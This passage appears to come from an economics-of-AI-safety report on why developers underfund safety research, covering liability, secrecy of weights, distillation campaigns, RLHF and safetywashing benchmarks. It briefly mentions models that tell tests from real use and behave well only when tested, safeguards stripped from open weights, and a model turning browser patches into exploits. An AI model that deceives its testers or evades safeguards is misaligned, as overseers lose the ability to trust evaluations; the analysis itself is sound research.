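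Work on rare disasters gives no such advantage. A developer that cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 will usually look no different from its rivals for decades. If research on false answers wins customers this year and research on disasters doesn't, a company competing for market share will choose the research on false answers. This pressure may be strongest for start-ups, because their investors expect fast growth and may abandon a company that falls behind.

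Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. These cases are consistent with the theory, but they do not show how much research the companies were doing overall.

Trout also cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which about 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. That share was much the same whether or not the question gave biased AI as an example of a safety problem, but fewer people answered "much more" when it did. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected than problems like bias. The change in emphasis is weak evidence for that, and the survey measured opinions rather than spending.

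The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats market failures as one obstacle to managing AI risks, including harm to third parties and competition that rewards speed over safety. It also describes some voluntary effort. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

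Few customers would pay extra for a model that refuses to help make a weapon, so the companies must have had other reasons to add such safeguards. Some may have feared scandal or regulation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also stress that people who work at AI companies, and invest in them, care about what their products do. Their analysis assumes that companies care only about profit in order to study a bad case, but they do not find that assumption plausible. Voluntary safeguards are evidence against the simplest version of the underfunding argument, but they do not show that companies do enough.

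### What customers can observe

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. A passenger cannot judge the software that flies an aeroplane, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expected buyers of advanced AI to have the same difficulty. Waiting to see which systems fail is a bad way for buyers to learn about failures that are catastrophic or irreversible.

By 2025, customers could judge some qualities of AI products quite well. Trout notes that public rankings compare how often chatbots make things up, and that reviewers report how well models write code. Users know much less about what happens to their data, and people whose delusions a chatbot has slowly reinforced may not notice that anything is wrong. A business that uses AI throughout its operations may also struggle to foresee failures, because the systems are complicated and change quickly, and their training data is often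 secret.

Sellers can make some kinds of safety more visible by promising to pay for failures. Such a promise is easier to judge than a technical report, and it gives the seller a reason to prevent the failure. Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims. Insurers have also begun to cover ordinary AI failures, but Trout found that these new products covered only small and medium accidents affecting customers.

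Developers may not know how safe their own systems are either. An overconfident company will invest too little in safety even if it would have to pay for every accident. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. If so, both the developer and its customers may learn less from a good test result than they think.

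Even perfectly informed customers have little reason to pay to prevent harm to others. Courts use software to estimate how likely someone awaiting trial is to reoffend. If the software is biased, the defendant suffers, not the court that bought it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make the same point about a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people inside.

Competition to release first makes the shortfall in safety funding worse. A company in a race gains from releasing its system early, so a month of testing costs it some of that gain as well as the testers' wages. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, the others have a reason to do the same. But the first company to market does not always have an advantage, and later entrants can learn from its mistakes. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield therefore present the race as a pessimistic case rather than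 a prediction. They add that drug companies also want to be first, yet seldom race to sell dangerous medicines. They think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make failures expensive enough to deter them.

### What liability adds

Liability can give a developer a reason to prevent harm to people who never bought its product. If a novelist can sue when a model reproduces her work, the developer can save money by preventing this. Liability matters most for these third parties, because customers can also protect themselves by buying from another developer.

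Liability seems to have much the same effect whether it falls on the provider or on the firms that use its model. In an extension of Tsoy's economic model, dividing the same liability differently between them changes neither safety nor anyone's profit, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Adding new liability raises spending on safety if more data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business smaller and less profitable, and spending on safety may even fall.

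The threat of damages weakens when a company could not pay them. Suppose a developer has $2 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. Research that halved this risk would save society an average of $100 million a year. But the developer can lose only its $2 billion, so the research is worth $10 million a year to it. It would not spend $30 million a year on that research. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. According to Trout, studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's work on drilling companies, have found strong evidence of this effect.

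Trout asked whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem. This conclusion holds only for losses of about that size, and some of the disasters that researchers fear would cost far more. No company could pay the damages from a large enough disaster.

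Fear of bankruptcy can also make a company either more or less careful. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric found that a firm may take more care than is efficient if a lawsuit is the main threat to its survival, because it would lose its future profits along with its current assets. If the main threat is poor sales, it takes too little care. Trout thinks most AI start-ups are in this second group, since falling behind is a more immediate danger to them than a rare accident. Compulsory insurance would make them pay for some of the accident risk in advance, if insurers could price it.

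Courts also have to trace the harm to someone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield doubt that anyone could hold one company responsible if many companies' models make people trust online information less. People not yet born also cannot sue over harm they will suffer.

Even if liability covered every harm and every company could pay, developers would still have no reason to produce knowledge for one another, because liability does not reward a company for the harm it helps a rival avoid. In the earlier model of five developers, each had to pay for all the harm its own systems did, but still spent only a third of the best amount because it ignored what its rivals learned from its research.

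### Which safety research the market will fund

A developer motivated by profit will fund a safety project when

S + L > C

where S is the extra profit from selling a safer product, including any gain in reputation, L is the reduction in damages it expects to pay, and C is the cost of the project. What rivals and the public gain does not enter the calculation unless customers or courts turn it into money for the developer. The table applies this rule to four invented projects that cost $20 million each, with gains in millions of dollars.

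| Project | Profit from safer product (S) | Damages avoided (L) | Gain to rivals | Other public gain | Does the developer fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false answers | 60 | 5 | 20 | 10 | Yes, to win customers |
| No copying of protected text | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 | Yes, to avoid lawsuits |
| Better filter for weapons requests | 2 | 10 | 10 | 200 | No |
| Method for detecting models that deceive their testers | 8 | 6 | 60 | 150 | No |

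Developers are most likely to fund research on failures that often and visibly hurt paying customers, or that lead to lawsuits they could lose and would have the money to pay for. They are least likely to fund research on rare disasters that would mainly hurt third parties, or on general methods that would help all developers about equally. One project can address both kinds of problem. For example, interpretability research may recover its cost by helping engineers fix ordinary errors, even if its greatest value is in detecting a danger that no customer has seen.

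A project's place in the table can change. If large customers began to demand independent tests for deception, the last project might earn $25 million in sales instead of $8 million, and the developer would fund it.

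## What secrecy of weights and training methods excludes

Large customers might one day demand an independent test for deception, but the developer would control how much access the testers get. Testers who can only type questions and read answers may pass a model that behaves well only in tests. To look for deception inside the model, they need its weights, which most leading developers keep secret so that competitors can't use them.

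Secrecy about weights and training methods prevents rivals from using a developer's safety research for free, which gives the developer more reason to do that research. But it also excludes universities, non-profits and customers, who might have added to the research or checked it.

### Five kinds of secret

The table shows what each group loses when a developer keeps something to itself.

| Secret | What a rival loses | What an outside safety researcher loses |
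|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model that it could run and alter | The means to look inside the model and retrain it |
| Training methods | Months of experiments that it could have skipped | The means to trace a fault to its cause |
| Safety methods | A safeguard that it could install | The chance to find holes in the safeguard and mend them |
| Test results | A view of a competitor's weak points | Evidence about which dangers are growing |
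| Failure reports | A warning against the same mistake | Evidence from real use, which is hard to recreate in a laboratory |

Companies have the strongest commercial reason for secrecy about the items at the top of the table, because rivals would gain most from them. That reason is weak for items at the bottom, such as the training failure report discussed earlier, though publishing such a report might help someone sue the company. The researcher's loss from secrecy does not shrink in the same way from the top of the table to the bottom.

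Stephen Casper and colleagues made an early case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the numbers inside the model as it works, calculate which changes to a request are most likely to make the model misbehave, and retrain it to test whether a dangerous ability is missing or only hidden. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors also need the developer's documents, code and internal test results.

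Those documents matter because it is hard to tell from a model's weights why it behaves as it does. A chatbot that flatters its users might have learned to do so from its original training text, from human raters who preferred flattering answers, or from a mistake in how the developer scored answers. A researcher with only the weights could show that the chatbot flatters users, but would struggle to tell other developers how to avoid the problem. This difficulty may be growing, since Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

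A supervised session on the developer's own servers may be enough, though, without giving the researcher a copy of the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, this revealed hacking abilities that are almost impossible to reach through the public interface. A university team that relied on that interface would probably have missed them.

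*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 companies disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and what happens once people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline because the team made several indicators stricter and scored some secretive companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Some disclosures did disappear, such as the computing power behind AI21 Labs' model, which the company published in 2024 but not in 2025. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

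### Patents and trade secrets

The law protects inventions mainly through patents and trade secrets. A patent application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the owner can usually stop others from using the invention for 20 years from the application date. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. This protection can last forever, but it covers only theft and broken promises. Rivals may generally use the information if they discover it independently or work it out from a product they bought.

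Patenting a safety filter would let outsiders read how it works and look for flaws while its owner still collected fees. But the patent owner could also stop a rival from installing a safeguard that the rival had invented independently, which the owner of a trade secret cannot do.

Developers are usually better off keeping training methods secret than patenting them. A patent is worth little if its owner cannot tell who is infringing it, and rivals train their models inside their own data centres. Patent offices may also take years to grant a patent, by which time the method may be obsolete. Patents suit weights even less, because a rival could train a model that does much the same thing with different weights. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety.

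### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A company that keeps its knowledge secret also has trouble selling it, because a buyer cannot judge an idea before seeing it and need not pay afterwards. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox.

Suppose developer A has found a way to halve the number of successful attacks on a chatbot. The method would be worth $30 million to developer B, and A offers it for $10 million. If A shows only a chart of its results, B cannot tell whether the method would work on B's model or whether B's engineers already use something similar. If A explains the method, B can use it without paying. B might bid without seeing the method, but if it believes that only one in five methods offered this way is sound, it will pay at most $6 million, and A will refuse. B then goes without a method that A could have shared at almost no cost.

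A patent solves the problem, because A can then explain the method and still charge for it. B could also sign a contract promising not to use what it sees, but it may refuse if its own engineers are working on something similar. A third solution is for A to run the method on its own servers and sell it as a service, so that B can measure how many attacks it stops without learning how. That might work for a filter, if B were willing to send its customers' requests to a competitor. It would not work for a method that changes how a model is trained, or for a failure report, which is useful only to someone who can read it.

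Capabilities research avoids the paradox much more easily, because a developer that finds a better training method can sell the model's answers, which customers can try before they pay, without revealing the method. Secrecy therefore helps developers profit from capabilities research, but not much from safety knowledge that would mostly help other developers.

### How knowledge gets out

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes several ways in which smaller developers learn from larger ones. Researchers gossip, change employers (for example, from OpenAI to the French company Mistral), and reconstruct a rival's work from whatever is public.

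A product launch shows others that the product is possible, even if its maker publishes nothing. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers produced similar models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

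The leading developers also learn from others by reading academic papers, studying open-weight models and hiring from universities. They can pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher typically earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

A rival would gain the most in one step by stealing a model's weights, because the file of weights is the complete model. The best-known theft case so far concerns documents rather than weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

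### Distillation

A company that sells a model's answers also reveals samples of the model's abilities. In distillation, another company sends the model a very large number of requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones, without ever seeing the original model's weights.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But most leading companies forbid customers to distil their models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of breaking this rule with its Claude models in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges, 13 million of them by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected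 nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which is useful for training a model to reason. Other requests had Claude grade answers, so that its judgements could guide another model's training.

OpenAI made similar charges that month in a memo to a US House committee, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research. In September, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). At the end of that month, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported a new accusation by OpenAI against Moonshot.

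The accusers have an interest in making these claims. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to protect a monopoly. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that many people accuse the American companies of training on other people's data without permission. These replies question the accusers' motives more than their facts. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract abilities from American models.

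It is harder to tell how much the distillers gained. A distiller gets less than the weights themselves, although Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of the best models. Some of the clearest public figures come from open-weight models, because anyone can compare the copy with the original. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a set of competition maths problems. A model with 32 billion weights, distilled from it, scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs several times over, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the advantage that the leading American companies have. It also expects distillers to need large-scale training by trial and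 error to match the leaders at reasoning.

Distillation is cheap for what it delivers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate), which would cost $1.5 million at an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens.

A distiller also chooses what to copy. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This seems plausible, because a company that wants a good programming assistant will collect programs rather than refusals, although it could collect refusals too. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors. So distillation can spread capabilities faster than safety, and the leakage rate, θ, may be higher for capabilities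 research than for safety research.

Safeguards can also slow the copying. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, did well on standard tests but was far behind American models at hacking. The Decoder suggests this may be because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which leaves distillers few such answers to train on. If so, a filter against misuse also protects the developer's lead, which gives the developer a private reason to pay for it.

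### How long a lead lasts

Companies' technical secrets leaked quickly long before AI. Edwin Mansfield reported in 1985, from data on 100 American firms, that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once the product or process existed, its details leaked within about a year.

Published science spreads faster than technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to trace ideas between companies and found a typical lag of 3.3 years for science, against 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. Citations take time to appear, so these lags are not comparable with Mansfield's. But the shorter lag for science suggests that publication benefits the companies that receive the ideas, even where the technology would have leaked anyway.

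Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May, it took the strongest open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The estimate depends on what "clearly" means, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher than the other model's. The average gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

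Even six months may be too low an estimate of how far open-weight models lag, because their developers seem to train more aggressively for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026.

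Developers can catch up without copying the leaders, so the lag does not measure how fast secrets escape. DeepSeek has made important discoveries of its own, and a developer can also close a gap by buying more chips. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), still use much more computing power on experiments than on the final training of their models. They would not need so many experiments if they could simply copy the leaders' methods. The lag shows how long a lead in capabilities is worth money, but it is weak evidence about θ for capabilities research and no evidence about θ for safety research.

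### What secrecy does to incentives

Secrecy raises the return to capabilities research by making a lead last longer. If a training method costs $300 million to find and brings in an extra $100 million a month until rivals catch up, a developer with a four-month lead earns $100 million after costs, while one with a two-month lead loses $100 million. Competition from open-weight models is already shrinking these leads. Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one popular ranking of chatbots, and its low price raised doubts about how long American developers could keep charging high prices, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

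A safety project that mainly protects strangers earns its developer nothing, however long the results stay secret. If it needs the same specialists as research that earns more when kept secret, secrecy makes the safety project relatively less attractive. But a profitable developer has more money to spend, including on safety work that brings no return.

Secrecy also lets a developer sell safety as a feature. Suppose a method that stops attackers from hijacking an AI agent costs $20 million to develop, and customers would pay the only developer that has it an extra $30 million. If rivals could copy the method at once, competition would eliminate most of the $30 million and nobody would develop it. Secrecy therefore increases the supply of safety research in this case, as it did in the model of five developers when customers moved to whichever company was more reliable, but it leaves customers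 of the other four developers unprotected.

Secrecy leads outside researchers to do less work or different work. Those who need weights have to study open-weight models, so they are behind by roughly the same four to seven months as those models. This is a limited handicap as long as somebody keeps releasing strong open-weight models. But leading developers do not always release their most capable models, and the newest dangers are likely to appear in those first. A finding about one model may also not apply to one trained by a different, secret method.

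Finally, secrecy can keep buyers from checking what they are told. Suppose two developers both claim to have halved the rate at which their models leak customers' private data. One has spent $30 million a year to do it, and the other has done nothing. Buyers who could check would pay the first developer an extra $50 million a year and the second nothing extra. If they cannot check and think half of such claims are true, they will pay each developer an extra $25 million. The honest developer then loses $5 million a year while the other gains $25 million, so neither will spend the $30 million next year.

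The 2025 transparency index suggests that buyers are often in this position. Companies publish plenty of test results, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, and such overlap can inflate test scores. One hopeful sign is that the three companies that scored highest on the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This may be because business customers ask harder questions and can buy elsewhere, though a comparison of 13 companies cannot show that.

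Keeping methods secret can reward a developer for safety research, but the developer can sell safety as a feature only if buyers can check that the feature works. It can largely avoid this conflict by keeping its method secret while letting outsiders test the result. If it also keeps the test results secret, it loses the reward.

### The case for closed weights

The usual argument for keeping weights secret is that it limits misuse. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests and close accounts. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

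Epoch AI described an example in October 2026. When the developers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A company hosting the model could try to block requests for such attacks, but nobody can block them when the model runs on a private computer.

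Keeping weights closed improves safety only temporarily, because others catch up. If open-weight models reach the same hacking skill six or seven months later, defenders have that long to find and repair weaknesses, perhaps with the closed model's help. The delay is valuable if defenders use it, but much less so if users install updates slowly or if nobody tells defenders what the closed model can do. Defenders' need for this information is another reason to publish test results even when the weights stay secret.

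Secrecy also protects income. According to Epoch AI, research costs are the main reason that AI companies do not yet make a profit. A company that lost its lead the day it released a model could not keep paying those costs. Capabilities research would shrink most, but companies fund their safety research from the same budget. Fear of theft is another reason for secrecy, since somebody could steal the weights from any outside researcher who had a copy. Supervised access on the developer's servers would address most of that concern.

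### The case for open weights

Open weights let anyone examine a model without its maker's permission. A doctoral student can look for signs of deception inside it and publish embarrassing findings without risking the loss of access. Others can repeat the experiment years later, when a company would have withdrawn a hosted model. Outsiders can check the figures on distillation from R1 by testing how much ability survives in the smaller models, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened to Claude.

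Open weights also let people remove safeguards, and no one has found a way to give the weights only to well-meaning users. Releasing them adds little danger if the model is no better at hacking or biology than what people can already download, but it might add a great deal if the model is the most capable in the world.

People can download an open-weight model and still know little about how its developer made it. Wan and colleagues found that two open-weight developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 on the transparency index, but three more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. Researchers also cannot count on companies continuing to release weights. Epoch AI points out that companies keep changing their minds about open weights, and in April 2026 it saw signs that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases.

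### More safety knowledge, or less?

In the earlier model of five rival developers, when half of all results leaked, each developer spent $17 million on safety research and could use $50 million worth of research. Under complete secrecy, both figures were $100 million.

Suppose outside researchers with good access would also do $60 million of work on rare disasters, which no developer would fund but all five could use. Under openness, each developer can then draw on $110 million of research. Under secrecy, the outsiders can do none of this work, and each developer has only its own $100 million. Yet total spending on safety research is $500 million under secrecy and only about $143 million under openness, largely because secretive developers pay to rediscover what the others know.

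In this example, secrecy more than triples spending and leaves every developer knowing slightly less. The result would reverse if outsiders contributed less than $50 million. It would also change if a dollar of research on disasters were worth more to the public than a dollar of research on reliability, which may well be the case.

Secrecy is therefore most likely to increase safety knowledge when companies compete for customers on safety, buyers can check their claims, and outsiders could add little. These conditions mostly hold for research on false answers, but not for research on deception or other rare dangers, where developers earn little and outsiders may do much of the work.

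The effects of secrecy also depend on what a developer keeps secret. Secret weights protect income and limit misuse, and supervised access could remove much of the obstacle to research. Secret training methods also protect income, but they make faults harder to explain, and open-weight models do not supply the missing information. Keeping test results and failure reports secret gives a developer little that it could sell, makes buyers unable to reward real safety, and leads other developers to repeat avoidable mistakes. Such secrecy probably lowers the supply of safety knowledge, whatever the effect of keeping weights and training methods secret. The main exception is a report detailed enough to help someone misuse a model.

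## When spreading safety knowledge raises risk

Safety knowledge can raise risk even when nobody uses it to attack anyone. A method that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful, which speeds up the race to build stronger ones. It may also make a developer confident enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back. The benefit to the public (e in the five-developer model) is then smaller than it looks and could be negative.

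### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind set out the modern version in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). They wanted to train AI systems on tasks whose goal is hard to write down as a formula. The method works as follows:

1. People look at pairs of attempts by the system and choose the better one in each pair.
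2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score attempts in a way that predicts these choices.
3. The system practises until its attempts get high scores.

If two attempts score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean a 73% chance that people prefer the first attempt. Providing 5,000 judgements took about five hours of human labour, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

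The early experiments used video games and simulated robots. OpenAI researchers then applied RLHF to language models, finished their first such project in 2019, and later helped bring the method into commercial products. The most successful was ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. UBS analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

Christiano defended this work in a 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers could hardly study the harder problems of supervising AI before they had a basic method that worked, and that several more ambitious proposals reuse parts of that method. He also thought that RLHF had done little to speed up AI, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later.

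Some readers of the essay thought that RLHF had mainly sped up the AI race. One argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was easy to use and because few people had noticed how good language models had become. He accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by 2% to 5%. He estimated that very advanced AI would arrive perhaps one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released it.

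The evidence in this exchange was weak. OpenAI had released similar models, one trained by imitation and one with RLHF, but their training data may also have differed. The reader who had made the $10 billion estimate later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that it looked unsellable, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess. The argument that others would have invented RLHF anyway reduces the good attributable to the early work as well as the harm.

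### What safety benchmarks measure

If safety and capability often improve together, a high safety score may show only that a model is generally capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chatbots in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined the chatbots' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capabilities score, weighted to bring out the largest differences between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

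Ren and colleagues then ranked the chatbots by capabilities score and compared that ranking with the one from each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they counted anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

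| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that users prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −37% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
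| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks mostly followed general capability. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting progress in general capability as progress in safety. Companies may do it for publicity and researchers to win grants. It can also happen innocently, because people tend to treat anything a safety team publishes as safety research.

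A score can mix safety and capability without anyone intending it. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For a model that always states the same confidence, it equals

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

and lower is better. Suppose that one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 80% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. The second is overconfident but scores 0.17, because it is right more often. Across chatbots, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a measure that leaves out the second term had a correlation of only 20%.

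These correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on many safety tests, perhaps without any safety research, so they are not evidence that safety research makes models more capable. Developers with larger budgets may also do more work on both safety and capabilities. A low correlation with capabilities does not make a safety benchmark good, since a test that measures nothing meaningful would also have one.

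The results suggest that extra funding would add most on problems that scaling made worse, such as flattery and dangerous knowledge. Larger models will probably avoid common misconceptions anyway, so research that only raises TruthfulQA scores may achieve little that developers would not have got by scaling up. The correlations can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues think some older tests of robustness to trick questions may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 they no longer did.

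### Too little safety inside a well-funded product

Developers now pay for RLHF, a safety technique, in order to sell chatbots, but this doesn't necessarily solve the funding problem. They choose which human judgements to buy, and the judgements that help sell products often differ from the ones that protect the public.

Suppose a developer pays people to compare answers to ordinary questions and to dangerous requests. As in the model of five developers, each further dollar spent on either is worth less than the one before. Considering only its own gains, the developer spends $48 million on ordinary questions and $2 million on dangerous requests. The public gains nothing extra from the spending on ordinary questions, but it gains nine times as much as the developer does from the spending on dangerous requests. The best level of spending on dangerous requests is then $20 million.

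Spending on the part of human feedback that protects the public is a tenth of what it should be. The technique still looks fairly well funded, because total spending is $50 million, about three-quarters of the best total of $68 million. If better chatbots also intensify a harmful race, even the $48 million spent on improving them may be more than is best for society. Either way, the developer could truthfully report spending $50 million on a safety technique.

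### News about a race

Sharing can also change how careful competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more and a team gains less by taking fewer precautions.

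A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 minus the enmity between them. With enmity at 0, it does not mind who wins, and with enmity at 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The precautions that teams take depend on what they know:

- If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses s = μ / (n × enmity).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × enmity).
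- If everyone knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses s = lead / enmity, where the lead is its advantage in capability over the second team.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team takes full precautions. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster with two teams.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
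| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that does not know its own capability cannot tell when skipping precautions is worth the risk. Weak teams take risks once they know their own capability. If teams know everyone's capability, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Ignorance gives less protection when more teams compete. With five teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is 60% even if no team knows its own or anyone else's capability.

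Real developers know a lot about their own systems, so the choice is usually between the last two rows. Publishing capabilities raises the risk in one example and lowers it in the other, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, so the model does not support a general rule of secrecy. It also covers news of progress rather than safety methods, so it applies mainly to how developers publish their test results.

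### When safer technology invites more risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), studies safety methods more directly. It models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can wait, use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

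Losing is bad for a state, but a disaster is worse. If the harm from a disaster is 1, the harm from losing is a number between 0 and 1, which again measures enmity.

Making the powerful version safer reduces the chance of disaster each time a state uses it. But states also become more willing to use it when they would otherwise have waited or chosen the weaker version, an effect called risk compensation. In one numerical example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17% per attempt. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20%, the leader can wait too, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

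A simpler invented game shows why. Two rivals each choose a powerful system or a cautious one. A powerful system always beats a cautious one, and if both rivals choose the same kind, each wins half the time. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, with a probability of 1% if it is cautious. A disaster subtracts 100 points from each rival's score, and losing subtracts 30.

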